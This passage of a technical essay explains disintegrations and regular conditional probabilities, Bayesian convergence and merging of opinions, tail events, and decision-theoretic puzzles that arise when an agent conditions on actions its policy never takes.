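This doesn't depend on which B and C we use to describe the event. If B and B′ have the same part inside M, they differ only on a Borel set outside M, and every such set has length 0. The same argument works for C. Taking B = C shows that Borel sets keep their usual lengths. M has probability 1/2 and is independent of every Borel set.

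Suppose we draw a point x from this distribution and observe its exact position. Conditional probabilities exist for each event taken separately. The probability of M given x is 1/2 for every x, because M contains half the probability of each Borel set. The probability of a Borel set given x is 1 if x belongs to it and 0 if not.

Suppose a kernel K combined these answers. For almost every x, K_x would have to give the right value, 0 or 1, to all intervals with rational endpoints at once, since there are only countably many of them. The intervals that contain x would have probability 1 and shrink to x, so K_x would put probability 1 on the single point x. It would then give M probability 1 if x is in M and 0 if it is not. But the averaging condition requires K_x to give M probability 1/2 for almost every x, so no such kernel exists.

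Sets of this kind exist among infinite histories too. For a fair coin, the axiom of choice implies that there is a set that contains exactly one of each sequence and its mirror image (heads and tails exchanged), and that changing finitely many tosses never moves a sequence into or out of the set. This set has outer measure 1 and inner measure 0. It isn't in the sigma-algebra generated by the cylinder events, so the counterexample doesn't arise for an agent whose beliefs cover only that sigma-algebra.

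### The disintegration theorem

The existence result is more useful as a statement about joint distributions. In Hirata's formal version, X is any measurable space, Y is a standard Borel space, and ν is a sigma-finite measure on the pairs (x, y). (A measure is sigma-finite if the space splits into countably many pieces of finite measure, as it does for every probability distribution.) Let ν_X be the marginal of ν, which gives a set A of first coordinates the measure ν(A × Y), and assume that ν_X is sigma-finite too. Then there is a kernel κ of probability distributions on Y such that

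ν(A × B) = ∫ κ_x(B) ν_X(dx), with the integral taken over A,

for all measurable sets A and B. Any two kernels with this property are equal at ν_X-almost every x.

So a joint distribution is equivalent to a marginal combined with a kernel. We can easily build the joint distribution from these by drawing x from the marginal and then y from κ_x. Degenne describes this operation as generating data sequentially, and the product of policy and environment probabilities that defines P for an agent is an instance of it. The theorem lets us go the other way and split a joint distribution into a marginal and a kernel. It also lets us swap the order of the variables, which inference requires. For example, we may specify a joint distribution by drawing a parameter and then a reading that depends on it, and then disintegrate it into the marginal distribution of the reading and a kernel that gives the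 distribution of the parameter for each reading.

Only the space Y of things still to be predicted has to be standard Borel, while the observation may take values in any measurable space. In the counterexample with M, the observation was an ordinary real number, and the events to be predicted caused the problem.

The assumption about the marginal matters only for infinite measures. Area on the plane is sigma-finite, but its projection onto an axis gives every set measure zero or infinity. Chang and Pollard therefore allow another measure to replace the marginal. They split area into ordinary length along each vertical line and combine the lines using length along the horizontal axis. The textbook formula for a conditional density, joint density over marginal density, then follows as a special case. *Sheaf Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2026) proves a similar theorem for sigma-finite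 measures on Polish spaces, which have a countable dense subset and a topology given by some complete metric.

Two disintegrations agree on all events outside a single null set. This is stronger than uniqueness in Kolmogorov's original definition, where two versions agree outside a null set that may depend on the event. The proof in *The nonequilibrium statistical mechanics of Markov interacting particles* (2026) again relies on countability. For each set in a countable collection that generates the Borel sets, the two kernels agree outside a null set. The union of these null sets is also null, and outside it the agreement extends to every Borel set.

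### Distributions that live on fibres

In many problems the observation T is a function of the outcome rather than a separate coordinate. The outcomes that produce the value t form the *fibre* of t. If we measure the distance of a point in the plane from the origin, the fibres are circles. If an agent records its first ten steps, the fibres are cylinder events.

Chang and Pollard define a disintegration of P with respect to T as a family of distributions P_t that averages back to P and in which, for almost every t, P_t gives probability 1 to the fibre of t. The second condition, that T = t is certain given T = t, failed for the limits obtained for a walk conditioned to avoid a barrier. A regular conditional probability satisfies it if the sigma-algebra on the values of T is countably generated and contains every singleton. The proof is the same argument that showed, in the counterexample,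 that K_x puts all its mass on the point x. Without such conditions, a regular conditional probability can be *improper*, meaning that it gives positive probability to outcomes that the observation has ruled out.

Chang and Pollard's existence theorem assumes a little more about the outcome space than pure measure theory does. For probability distributions, a complete metric space with a countable dense subset is enough, and infinite histories over finite alphabets form such a space. Chang and Pollard argue that statisticians will rarely need the lost generality, and that giving it up lets them reason as they already do in private. Given T = t, they can replace T by the constant t inside an expectation, a step that Kolmogorov's definition alone does not directly justify.

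One of their examples concerns a point (X, Y) that is uniform on a square with corners at 0 and at an unknown length θ along each axis. We observe only M, the larger of the two coordinates. The fibre of m consists of two edges of a smaller square, on which one coordinate equals m and the other is smaller. The conditional distribution is uniform along these two edges. The mean of X given M = m is therefore

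½ × m + ½ × m/2 = ¾ m,

or 0.6 for m = 0.8. This averages back correctly: M has mean 2θ/3, and three quarters of that is θ/2, the mean of X. The conditional distribution does not involve θ, so once we know M, the exact position of the point tells us nothing more about the size of the square. The usual calculation with densities would have to invent a second variable to accompany M and transform the plane smoothly, although the maximum has a kink where X = Y. With disintegrations we can write down the obvious candidate and check that it averages to the right thing.

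Uniqueness also makes some symmetry arguments rigorous. Suppose a point in the plane has independent standard normal coordinates, and we learn its distance from the origin. Rotating the plane about the origin preserves the normal distribution and maps each circle around the origin to itself, so rotating every conditional distribution gives another disintegration of P. By uniqueness, the rotated and unrotated versions agree for almost every radius. Each rotation has its own exceptional null set, so Chang and Pollard use countably many rotations, which are enough here to force the uniform distribution on almost every circle. The argument fails for the meridians on the globe because a rotation that slides the Greenwich circle along itself carries most other meridians to circles that are not meridians.

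### A noisy reading

Suppose a parameter θ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). An instrument reports Y = θ + ε, where the noise ε is also N(0, 1) and independent of θ. If the instrument reads 2, what should we believe about θ?

The reading has probability zero, but the joint distribution has a density,

p(θ, y) = 1/(2π) × exp(−θ²/2 − (y − θ)²/2).

Y is a sum of two independent standard normal variables, so its distribution is N(0, 2), with density exp(−y²/4)/(2√π). Dividing the first by the second gives

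p(θ | y) = 1/√π × exp(−θ² + yθ − y²/4) = 1/√π × exp(−(θ − y/2)²).

This is the density of N(y/2, 1/2). Given a reading of 2, θ has distribution N(1, 1/2). Its mean is halfway between the prior mean and the reading, and its variance is half the prior variance. The probability that θ is positive has risen from 0.5 to about 0.92.

To check that the formula defines a disintegration, we draw y from N(0, 2) and then θ from N(y/2, 1/2). The first step contributes a variance of 2/4 = 1/2 and the second another 1/2, so θ has mean 0 and variance 1, as it did at the start. The same algebra in reverse recovers the whole joint density.

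Taking limits gives the same answer. If we know only that the reading is between 1.9 and 2.1, the elementary form of Bayes' rule gives θ a mean of about 0.998 and a variance of about 0.501. Boeken explains why we can expect this. For any probability distribution on ordinary n-dimensional space, the average of an integrable function over shrinking balls tends to its value at the centre, for almost every centre. So if the observation is a list of n numbers, conditioning on smaller and smaller balls around the observed list recovers the conditional expectation for almost every list. The balls have to shrink in the space of observations, because different ways of thickening the fibre itself correspond to different observations.

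*Constructive Disintegration and Conditional Modes* (Da Costa, Pförtner and Cockayne, 2025) derives the usual statistical form of Bayes' theorem from the definition of a disintegration. In this form, the posterior density relative to the prior is the likelihood of the reading divided by the reading's overall density. At θ = 1 and y = 2 the ratio is 0.242/0.104, so the observation makes values near 1 about 2.3 times as probable as before. The theorem requires all the likelihoods to have densities with respect to one common sigma-finite measure. If the instrument had no noise, the likelihood for each θ would be a point mass at θ. The common measure would then have to give positive weight to each of uncountably many points, which no sigma-finite measure can do. The formula would not apply, but the disintegration would still exist and would put all the probability on θ = 2.

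### Restricting a density to a surface

The theorem guarantees that a disintegration exists but gives no formula for it. In practice, people often restrict the density of the original distribution to the surface that fits the observation and rescale it to integrate to 1. Da Costa and colleagues show that this shortcut, which they describe as folklore in machine learning, can be badly wrong.

In their example, a point (x₁, x₂) has a standard normal distribution on the plane, and we observe h = x₁² + 4x₂². The fibres are ellipses twice as wide as they are high. The fibre of h = 1 runs through (1, 0) and (0, ½). Up to a common constant, the normal density is exp(−½) ≈ 0.61 at the first point and exp(−⅛) ≈ 0.88 at the second. The restricted density is therefore highest at the top and bottom of the ellipse, where it is about 1.45 times its value at the left and right ends.

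But the observed ellipse is one of a family, and the ellipses are not evenly spaced. The strip between h = 1 and h = 1.04 is about 0.02 wide at (1, 0) and about 0.01 wide at (0, ½), because h changes twice as fast there. The correct conditional density must account for the strip's varying width, so we divide the restricted density by the rate at which h changes, |∇h|. That gives 0.61/2 ≈ 0.30 at (1, 0) and 0.88/4 ≈ 0.22 at (0, ½). The density is now highest at the left and right ends of the ellipse, whereas the shortcut made it highest at the top and bottom.

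In general, for a smooth observation with a single numerical value,

conditional density ∝ original density / |∇h|,

where both densities are relative to length, area or volume along the fibre. For several measurements at once, a determinant takes the place of |∇h|. If h is linear, the factor is constant and the shortcut is correct, which is one reason why it survives. It is also correct when we condition a normal distribution on its distance from the origin, since that distance changes at the same rate all round a circle.

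The correction depends on the neighbouring fibres as well as the one we observed. Boeken gives the example of a point distributed uniformly on a disc of radius 1. The probability that the point is more than 1/2 from the centre is 1/2 given that it lies on the vertical line through the centre, but 3/4 given that its angle is 90 degrees. The angle changes at the rate 1/r at distance r from the centre, so the correction multiplies the constant density by r. Da Costa and colleagues prove that relabelling the values of the observation makes no difference as long as the family of fibres and the observed fibre stay the same. This fits the view of Gyenis and colleagues that a null event has a conditional distribution only as a member of a family.

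Disintegration satisfies the law of total probability, which the restriction shortcut generally does not. The law matters when all the values of the observation are possible measurements, as in most of Bayesian statistics. In some numerical methods, however, the "observation" is that an equation's error is exactly zero, and no other value would mean anything. Da Costa and colleagues see no clear reason in such a case to make the answers average correctly over errors that nobody would ever report, and suggest that restriction may be more appropriate. Unlike disintegration, restriction requires a way to measure distance on the original space.

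### What "almost every" leaves free

The disintegration theorem does not imply that the posterior for a reading of 2 is N(1, 1/2). If we change the kernel N(y/2, 1/2) only at y = 2, so that a reading of 2 gives N(100, 1), the new kernel still satisfies every condition of the theorem. It averages to the same joint distribution because a single reading has probability zero. The same is true if we change the kernel at every rational number. Since every finite decimal is rational, the theorem by itself does not determine the posterior for any reading that can be written as a finite decimal.

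This freedom is harmless for a real instrument, which rounds, because averaging the kernel over an interval of readings gives the same result for every version. An answer for the exact value 2 requires a further assumption, usually continuity. Two kernels that vary continuously with the reading and agree at almost every reading also agree at 2, because every interval around 2 has positive probability and so contains readings at which they agree. N(y/2, 1/2) is the only continuous version.

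Continuity depends on which observations count as close to each other, and the store of seeds shows how much that can matter. Suppose the store starts with two seeds and we observe the day on which it runs out. All the histories that end on a given day are equally probable, so we can count them. One of the two histories that end on day 4 begins with a gain. The fraction that begin with a gain is 3/5 for day 6 and 9/14 for day 8, and it tends to 3/4 as the day gets later. Averaging alone does not determine the answer for "never". If we treat "never" as the limit of later and later days and require continuity there, the answer must be 3/4, which is also what the survival limit gives.

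Now let the observation be the largest number of seeds the store ever holds. Starting from a store of k seeds, the probability that the maximum is exactly N, for N ≥ k, is 2ᵏ − 1 times a factor that depends only on N. The probability of a first-day gain is therefore 7/9 given any finite maximum of 3 or more, and continuity gives 7/9 for a store that grows without bound. This event is the same as "never runs out" except that it excludes the endless histories in which the store stays below some fixed size. Continuity nevertheless gives a different probability of a first-day gain for each of the two observations.

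When the possible observations are isolated from one another, continuity cannot help us choose among regular conditional probabilities. For the bird that always presses lever 1, let the observation be the first lever it presses. No levers are close to lever 3, so a regular conditional probability for this bird's P can give lever 3 any chance of releasing seeds, given that the bird presses it first.

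## Conditioning on a growing history, a whole history and its tail

As an agent's history grows, Bayes' rule determines the agent's beliefs at each step, as long as every finite beginning of the history has positive probability. We can then ask whether these beliefs converge, and to what.

### Lévy's upward theorem

Let X be a quantity with a finite expectation, such as the number that is 1 if some event occurs and 0 if it does not. Let Mₙ be the expected value of X given the first n steps. By Lévy's upward theorem, Mₙ converges to the conditional expectation of X given the whole infinite history, for almost every such history. If the infinite history determines X, this limit is the true value of X. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) counts the theorem among the cornerstones of Bayesian epistemology,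 because it implies that a Bayesian agent's estimates converge to the truth with probability 1.

Suppose a machine prints an endless sequence of independent 0s and 1s. Its bias, the probability of a 1, is either 1/3 or 2/3, and the two are equally likely at the outset. A 0 is twice as probable under bias 1/3 as under bias 2/3, so each 0 doubles the odds in favour of 1/3, and each 1 halves them. If d is the number of 0s so far minus the number of 1s, then

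P(bias 1/3 | first n observations) = 2ᵈ/(2ᵈ + 1).

If the bias is 1/3, d grows by about one every three observations. After 30 observations it is typically around 10, which makes the posterior about 0.999, and the posterior tends to 1 as the history grows. If the bias is 2/3, the posterior tends to 0. These limits are the right beliefs given the whole infinite history, because the bias can be determined from its limiting frequency of 1s.

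The theorem holds because the agent's current belief is always the average of its possible next beliefs. At a posterior of 2/3, for instance, the agent expects a 0 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. A 0 would raise the posterior to 4/5 and a 1 would lower it to 1/2, and

5/9 × 4/5 + 4/9 × 1/2 = 2/3.

A process with this property is a *martingale*. To see why it converges, treat the posterior as the price of a share. A trader buys a share when the price is 1/2 or less, sells it once the price reaches 2/3, and repeats. The expected profit is zero, since the expected next price always equals the current one. Each completed trade earns at least 1/6, and a trade still open at the end loses at most 1/2, because the price cannot fall below 0. So the expected number of completed trades, up to any date, is at most (1/2)/(1/6) = 3, and the probability of completing infinitely many is zero.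 The same argument works for any two prices a < b, with the bound a/(b − a). There are only countably many pairs of rational prices, so outside a single null set the posterior does not cross any such gap infinitely often, and therefore converges.

The limit of Mₙ is the conditional expectation of X given the whole history. For any cylinder event that fixes the first m steps, Mₙ and X have the same average over the event when n ≥ m, and this equality still holds in the limit. The limit therefore has the same average as X over every event in the sigma-algebra generated by the cylinder events, which is what defines the conditional expectation.

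### A history on which beliefs never settle

Suppose the machine prints 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on forever. The difference d alternates between 1 and 0, so the posterior for bias 1/3 goes 2/3, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and never converges. The trader would complete a trade every two steps, so this history belongs to the null set that the theorem excludes.

The agent can't detect this by finding that its record has probability zero, because the first 2m observations have probability (2/9)ᵐ, which is positive for every m. It expects each 0 with probability 1/2 and each 1 with probability 4/9, so no single observation surprises it much. Its predictions never improve, even though the sequence is easy to continue.

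There is also no good answer to what the agent should believe about the bias given this entire history. The posterior has no limit along it, and a regular conditional probability can take any value at a single null history. Requiring continuity doesn't determine a value either, because every cylinder event around the alternating history contains histories on which the posterior tends to 1 and others on which it tends to 0.

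The null set in Lévy's theorem is null under the agent's own measure. If the machine contains a circuit that alternates 0s and 1s, the exceptional history has probability 1 under the true environment, and the theorem promises nothing about what the agent will come to believe. Other environments outside the prior lead to different failures:

- Suppose the true bias is 1/2. Then d is a fair random walk, which returns to 0 infinitely often but spends most of its time far away. After 10,000 observations there is a probability of about 0.93 that the agent is more than 99.9 per cent sure of one of its two false hypotheses. It will later become equally sure of the other one, and keep switching forever.
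- Suppose the true bias is 0.6. Then d falls by about one every five observations, so the agent becomes certain of 2/3 and forecasts 2/3 forever after.

The second case is harder to detect because the agent's beliefs converge just as they would if it were right. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* describes a similar agent, which believes that one of two models is correct when the data in fact come from a mixture of both. Its posterior converges to the model closer to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average rate at which evidence accumulates against a model), and its forecasts stay wrong. One response is to replace the single prior with a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions.

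An agent with the right kind of prior might still worry about which histories the null set contains. Hermann Weyl complained in 1916 that theorems of this kind establish that a set of probability 1 exists without describing its members. For computable measures and several classes of computable quantities, Huttegger and colleagues show that beliefs converge to the truth on exactly those histories that are *algorithmically random*, meaning that they pass every computable test of typicality of a certain kind. The alternating history fails such tests, as does any other history of probability zero that a program can print.

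There can also be exceptional parameter values. Joseph Doob proved that the posterior concentrates on the true parameter for every parameter value outside a set with prior probability zero. QuantEcon cites work by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showing that these exceptions can matter in infinite-dimensional models, where the posterior can fail to concentrate on the true parameter even if it is in the prior's support.

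### Merging of opinions

How much does a prior have to share with the truth for its forecasts to become accurate? David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gave a sufficient condition in 1962. Let Q be the true measure on infinite histories and P the agent's. Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P if every event that is null under P is also null under Q. In that case, for Q-almost every infinite history,

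sup |P(A | first n steps) − Q(A | first n steps)| → 0 as n → ∞,

where the supremum is over all events A. The agent's opinions about the entire future *merge* with the truth, including those about events that no finite record can decide.

The condition holds whenever the prior gives the true environment some positive weight w. Then P(A) ≥ w Q(A), so P(A) = 0 implies Q(A) = 0. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses the theorem in this way for Bayesian mixtures over environments. For the machine with a true bias of 1/3, the distance between the agent's opinions and the truth is 1 minus the posterior for 1/3, because the measures for the two biases assign probability 1 to disjoint sets of infinite histories. The distance falls below 0.001 once d reaches 10. If the machine alternates, the distance is 1 at every step, because the agent always gives probability 0 to the machine alternating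 forever, an event with true probability 1.

The proof uses another martingale, the likelihood ratio Zₙ = Q(first n steps)/P(first n steps). Because Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, it has a density Z with respect to P over whole histories. Zₙ is the expected value of Z under P given the first n steps, so it converges to Z by Lévy's theorem. After n steps, the true distribution of the future has density Z/Zₙ relative to the agent's. This ratio tends to 1 under Q, because Z is almost surely positive there. QuantEcon's lecture gives the remaining step, from this limit to the supremum over all events.

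Even if every finite history has positive probability under P, the distance between the agent's probabilities and the true ones over the whole future may not shrink to 0. Suppose the agent's prior for a coin's bias is uniform between 0 and 1, and the true bias is 0.65. After k heads in n tosses, the agent gives heads on the next toss probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), which tends to 0.65. The event that the fraction of heads tends to exactly 0.65 has true probability 1, but the agent gives it probability 0 after any number of tosses, because its posterior is continuous and gives each single bias probability 0. The distance over the whole future therefore stays at 1.

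Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced *weak merging* in 1994 for cases like this, where only the forecasts of the next observation have to become accurate. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (*Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, 2025) use weak merging to characterise two standard kinds of algorithmic randomness. They measure the gap between successive forecasts by Kullback–Leibler divergence and sum the gaps over time. An agent that mostly cares about the near future can probably manage with weak merging, as the agent with the uniform prior does.

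The two agents can disagree completely about the whole future even as their forecasts approach each other. Suppose one agent expects independent normal observations with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other expects the same except that the m-th observation has mean c/√m, for some nonzero constant c. The gap between their forecasts shrinks to zero, but the squared gaps c²/m have an infinite sum. By a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, the distance over the whole future is therefore 1 at every step. If the means are c/m instead, the sum is finite and the opinions merge.

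Absolute continuity is also close to necessary. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives Kalai and Lehrer's converse: if every finite history possible under Q is also possible under P, and opinions about the whole future merge, then Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) also proves that the condition is essentially necessary.

The theorem gives no rate, and merging can be slow. QuantEcon simulates two agents predicting coin tosses. The first initially gives heads a probability of 1/9, and the second gives it 8/9. Over 80 runs with biases drawn from the first agent's prior, the average distance between their opinions about the whole future was still 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. It fell most slowly when the coin's probability of heads was below 1/250, because the second agent had considered such coins extremely improbable.

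### Tail events

In an infinite history of coin tosses, a *tail event* is one whose occurrence is never affected by changing finitely many tosses. "The fraction of heads tends to one half" and "tails comes up only finitely often" are tail events, but "the first toss is heads" is not. The tail events form a sigma-algebra called the *tail*.

For a fair coin, every tail event A has probability 0 or 1. This is Kolmogorov's zero-one law, and it follows from Lévy's theorem. For every n, A depends only on the tosses after the n-th, which are independent of the first n, so the probability of A given the first n tosses is always P(A). By Lévy's theorem, this conditional probability converges to 1 if A occurs and to 0 if it does not. Since it is constant, P(A) must be 0 or 1.

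The original fair-coin measure is a regular conditional probability for the sequence given its tail, because for any event B the constant P(B) satisfies the averaging requirement. Over a tail event of probability 1, the constant averages to P(B), as required. Over a tail event of probability 0, both sides of the requirement are 0.

This is reasonable for the first toss, which is independent of the tail. Now let E be the set of all sequences that agree with the actual one from some toss onwards. E is a tail event and it has occurred, so we wanted it to have probability 1 given the tail. But for each n, only 2ⁿ sequences agree with the actual one after toss n, so E is countable and has probability 0 under the fair-coin measure.

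This goes wrong when we approach the tail gradually. Suppose someone knows every toss after the n-th. Then 2ⁿ sequences remain possible, each with probability 2⁻ⁿ. As n grows, the person knows less, and the probability of each remaining sequence tends to 0. Once n is at least m, any event about the first m tosses has its original probability, so the limiting measure is the original one. E has probability 1 for every n but probability 0 in the limiting measure. The same thing happened when we conditioned the walk to tend to infinity, which is also a tail event when described in terms of the walk's steps.

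### Proper and improper conditional distributions

In *Improper Regular Conditional Distributions*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2001) study how improper a conditional distribution can be. A conditional distribution given a sigma-algebra G is *proper* at an outcome ω if it gives probability 1 to every event in G that contains ω, and *improper* there otherwise. It is *maximally improper* if, at almost every ω, it gives probability 0 to some event in G that contains ω. They argue that a conditional distribution that is improper at ω cannot represent coherent degrees of belief there, because coherence requires the condition to be certain.

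They prove that if G is countably generated (generated by a countable list of events), then every regular conditional probability given G is proper at almost every outcome. As with distributions on fibres, this holds because each event on the list has one exceptional null set, and their union is also null.

This covers what an agent observes. Finitely many events generate the information in the first n steps, and the countably many cylinder events generate the information in the whole infinite history. The tail is a smaller collection of events than the one for the whole history, but no countable list generates it. Suppose a countable list did generate the tail for the fair coin. Each event on the list has probability 0 or 1, so either it or its complement has probability 1. The intersection of these countably many probability-1 events also has probability 1. Any two sequences in the intersection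 belong to the same events on the list, and therefore to the same tail events, so the intersection lies within one class of sequences that eventually agree. Such a class has probability 0, which is a contradiction.

Another of their theorems covers the failure in general. An *atom* of G is a smallest set that G can distinguish, the intersection of all the events in G that contain a given outcome. Suppose G contains its atoms, P gives every event in G probability 0 or 1, and P gives every atom probability 0. Then P itself is a regular conditional probability given G, and it is maximally improper. For the tail, the atoms are the classes of sequences that eventually agree. Choosing another version doesn't help, because on a space of infinite histories any two versions agree outside a null set. (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2006), in *Correction*, amended the paper, but the arguments given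 here for the fair coin stand by themselves.)

The problem can arise even when tail events are not trivial. For the machine with bias 1/3 or 2/3, the tail determines the bias through the limiting frequency, and the conditional distribution given the tail is that of independent observations with this bias. It still gives probability 0 to the class of sequences that eventually agree with the actual one. The conditional distribution can also be improper for only some outcomes. If the coin is either fair or two-headed, the conditional distribution is proper when the tosses are eventually all heads, since it then puts probability 1 on the all-heads sequence. Otherwise it is the fair-coin measure and is improper.

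Berti and Rigo (2007), in *0-1 laws for regular conditional distributions*, show that a conditional distribution is proper at almost every outcome if and only if G becomes countably generated after some null event is removed. They also show that, for a tail, the conditional distribution at almost every outcome gives each tail event probability 0 or 1. So in the improper cases it gives E probability 0 even though E occurred, rather than a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

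### What it means to know the tail

We could blame the reading of "given G" as "knowing, for each event in G, whether it occurred". Berti, Dreassi and Rigo, in *A Notion of Conditional Probability and Some of Its Consequences*, regard this reading as dangerous. Suppose a number is drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and G contains every countable set and every set with a countable complement. Someone who knew which events in G had occurred would know the number exactly, because G contains the set {x} for every x in [0, 1]. Yet every event in G has probability 0 or 1, so the original uniform distribution is still a regular conditional probability given G. The averaging requirement only constrains conditional probabilities on events of positive probability, and here those events all have probability 1, so they provide no information about the number.

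Berti and colleagues therefore study an alternative that they call a *strategy*. It must be proper everywhere and average back to the original measure, but it need not be measurable with respect to G. Strategies exist for the tail, but they are not unique. For example, the axiom of choice gives a set of outer measure 1 that contains exactly one representative from each class of sequences that eventually agree. One strategy puts all its probability, given the tail, on the representative of the observed class. This is proper, and a suitable distribution over the classes averages it back to the fair-coin measure. Reversing the first toss of every representative gives another strategy. Whatever the tail, one of the two strategies gives probability 1 to heads on the first toss and the other gives probability 1 to tails. Berti and colleagues consider non-uniqueness less serious if probabilities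 are subjective, but certainty about the first toss seems a lot to accept for the sake of properness.

Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss the alternative of giving up countable additivity. They cite a proof by Dubins that a finitely additive extension of the fair-coin measure has proper conditional distributions given the tail, and that averaging these over the classes recovers the extended measure. Given the tail, every sequence in the class can have probability 0 while the class has probability 1. Countable additivity rules this out because each class contains only countably many sequences.

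Seidenfeld and colleagues report that every probability that is finitely but not countably additive still violates the averaging requirement for some countable partition. Suppose someone picks two whole numbers independently, and each number has probability 0 of being picked. Given the first number, the second is larger with probability 1, because only finitely many whole numbers are less than or equal to the first. Given the second number, the first is larger with probability 1 for the same reason. Averaging over the first number would therefore give probability 1 that the second is larger, while averaging over the second would give probability 0.

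## Histories that the agent's own policy never reaches

Conditioning on tail events is unusual, but an agent has to consider alternative actions whenever it makes a choice. P does not specify what would follow an action that the agent's policy never takes.

### Two environments with one joint distribution

Suppose an agent can take action a or action b at each step, and its policy always takes a. Action a brings a reward of 0.6 in both environment μ and environment ν, while b brings 1 in μ and 0 in ν. The agent should therefore always take b in μ and a in ν. Under its policy, however, both environments induce the same measure P, which puts probability 1 on the infinite history in which the agent takes a and receives 0.6 forever.

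A disintegration of P by the first action can assign any reward to b, because b has weight 0 in every average. The same is true of lever 3 for the bird that always presses lever 1.

Two environments induce the same measure under a policy π exactly when they give the same observation probabilities after every history and action that π reaches with positive probability. If they agree at all of these points, the products that define P are the same. If they disagree at one of them, some history one step longer has different probabilities in the two environments.

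More data does not help the agent distinguish μ from ν. If they start with equal weight, each observation has probability 1 in both, so the weights stay at 1/2 forever. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem still applies, because the prior gives the true environment positive weight, but it only guarantees that the agent's opinions merge with the truth about a future in which it always takes a.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the same difficulty for a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. Given a sufficiently accurate description of that world, every action except the one the agent will take has probability zero. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by the expected utility conditional on taking them, which is undefined for those other actions, so it cannot compare them. Making the agent uncertain about its own choice would give every action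 a positive probability, but Soares and Fallenstein find this unsatisfactory, and the resulting conditional probabilities can be very misleading.

### The cosmic ray problem

Their example is an agent that is almost certain to take a suboptimal action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes the best action, its circuits are probably corrupted and it would pay a significant sum to be reset, so the best action looks bad.

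To put numbers on this, suppose a robot chooses between a left path worth 6 and a right path worth 10. With probability 0.001 a cosmic ray flips its choice, after which it has to pay 8 for a reset. Let q be the probability, by the robot's own estimate, that it will decide to go right. Then

P(ray | right) = 0.001 × (1 − q) / (0.001 × (1 − q) + 0.999 × q),

and the expected value of going right is 10 minus 8 times this probability. The expected value of going left is about 6 for every q in the table.

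| q | P(ray, given right) | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.91 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 9.99 |

A robot with q below 0.001 goes left, and one with q above 0.001 goes right, so either belief confirms itself. A robot that is sure it will decide to go left does so, and whenever it finds itself on the right-hand path, a ray has in fact hit it. Its probabilities are all accurate, but it still loses 4 on almost every trip.

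Soares and Fallenstein conclude that undefined conditional probabilities are not the main problem. Even when these probabilities are defined, conditioning on an action can introduce correlations with whatever would actually cause the agent to take it, and these correlations are irrelevant to what would happen if the agent chose that action.

A false belief about an action can persist without any cosmic rays if the agent never takes that action. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that chooses between a payoff of 5 and a payoff of 10. The agent relies on a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements the way a market of betting programs sets prices. One wealthy trader can use bets conditional on the agent taking the 10 to make the 10 look worse than the 5. The agent then takes the 5, which voids those bets, so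 the trader keeps its money and can do the same in the next round.

A common fix is to make the agent explore, by taking every action occasionally with some small probability ε. Conditional expectations are then well defined, and in this example the agent does learn to take the 10. But exploration has several costs:

- Estimates are poor for rare actions. *Musings on Exploration* points out that dividing by the probability of an event magnifies any error in the numerator. If an action has probability 0.001, an error of 0.0005 in the numerator becomes an error of 0.5 in the estimate.
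- Some actions are irreversible. An agent that takes a fatal action with probability 0.001 at each step has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps, and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000.
- An action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately. In the *Troll Bridge* problem, crossing a bridge is worth 1 and staying put is worth 0.5, but a troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses in order to explore. If the agent starts out not crossing, all its data show that crossing is worth 0.

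The last case is the cosmic ray problem with the agent's own randomisation in place of the ray. *Musings on Exploration* calls the troll unfair because the troll attacks the ability to run randomised trials, which is how one learns about causes at all. Its main objection to forced exploration is that it can make the agent take irreversible actions. It proposes that the agent explore only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by exploring, and does not expect the action to be a trap.

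### Keeping the environment as a kernel

The most direct solution is not to discard the environment in the first place. An environment μ is defined even where the policy never goes, so the value of an action can be calculated as

Q(h, a) = Σ μ(o | h, a) × (reward from o + value of continuing after h, a and o),

where the sum is over observations o. The policy's probability of taking a does not appear, so nothing goes wrong when it is 0.

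If the agent is uncertain between μ and ν, with weight 1/2 on each, the expected reward from b on a single step is 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 from a. With two steps left, though, the agent should try b first. It gets 0.5 on average from the first step and learns which environment it is in. On the second step it can then choose b for a reward of 1 or a for a reward of 0.6, depending on the environment, which averages 0.8. The expected total is 1.3, compared with 1.2 for taking a twice. *Musings on Exploration* recommends this kind of exploration, and the agent needs the rewards for b under each hypothesis to calculate that trying b is better.

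The agent must also update the weights without using the probabilities of its own actions. After a history h, the weight of each environment is proportional to its prior weight times the probabilities it gave to the observations in h, given the actions. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), updating on observations but not on actions corresponds to *causal decision theory*, in which the agent evaluates an action as an intervention from outside, written do(a). Setting the robot's action to "right" by intervention leaves the probability of a ray at 0.001. Going right is therefore worth 9.992 and going left 5.992, whatever the robot believes about its own choice.

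The same work nevertheless uses ordinary conditioning for its own agents, because these agents are part of the world they model and their hypotheses predict actions as well as observations. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) finds two natural ways to extend evidential decision theory to many steps, depending on whether the agent updates on its next action or on its entire policy, but only one way to extend causal decision theory. Both evidential versions can still require division by zero, because an agent that is certain of its deterministic policy assigns probability zero to any other next action and any other policy.

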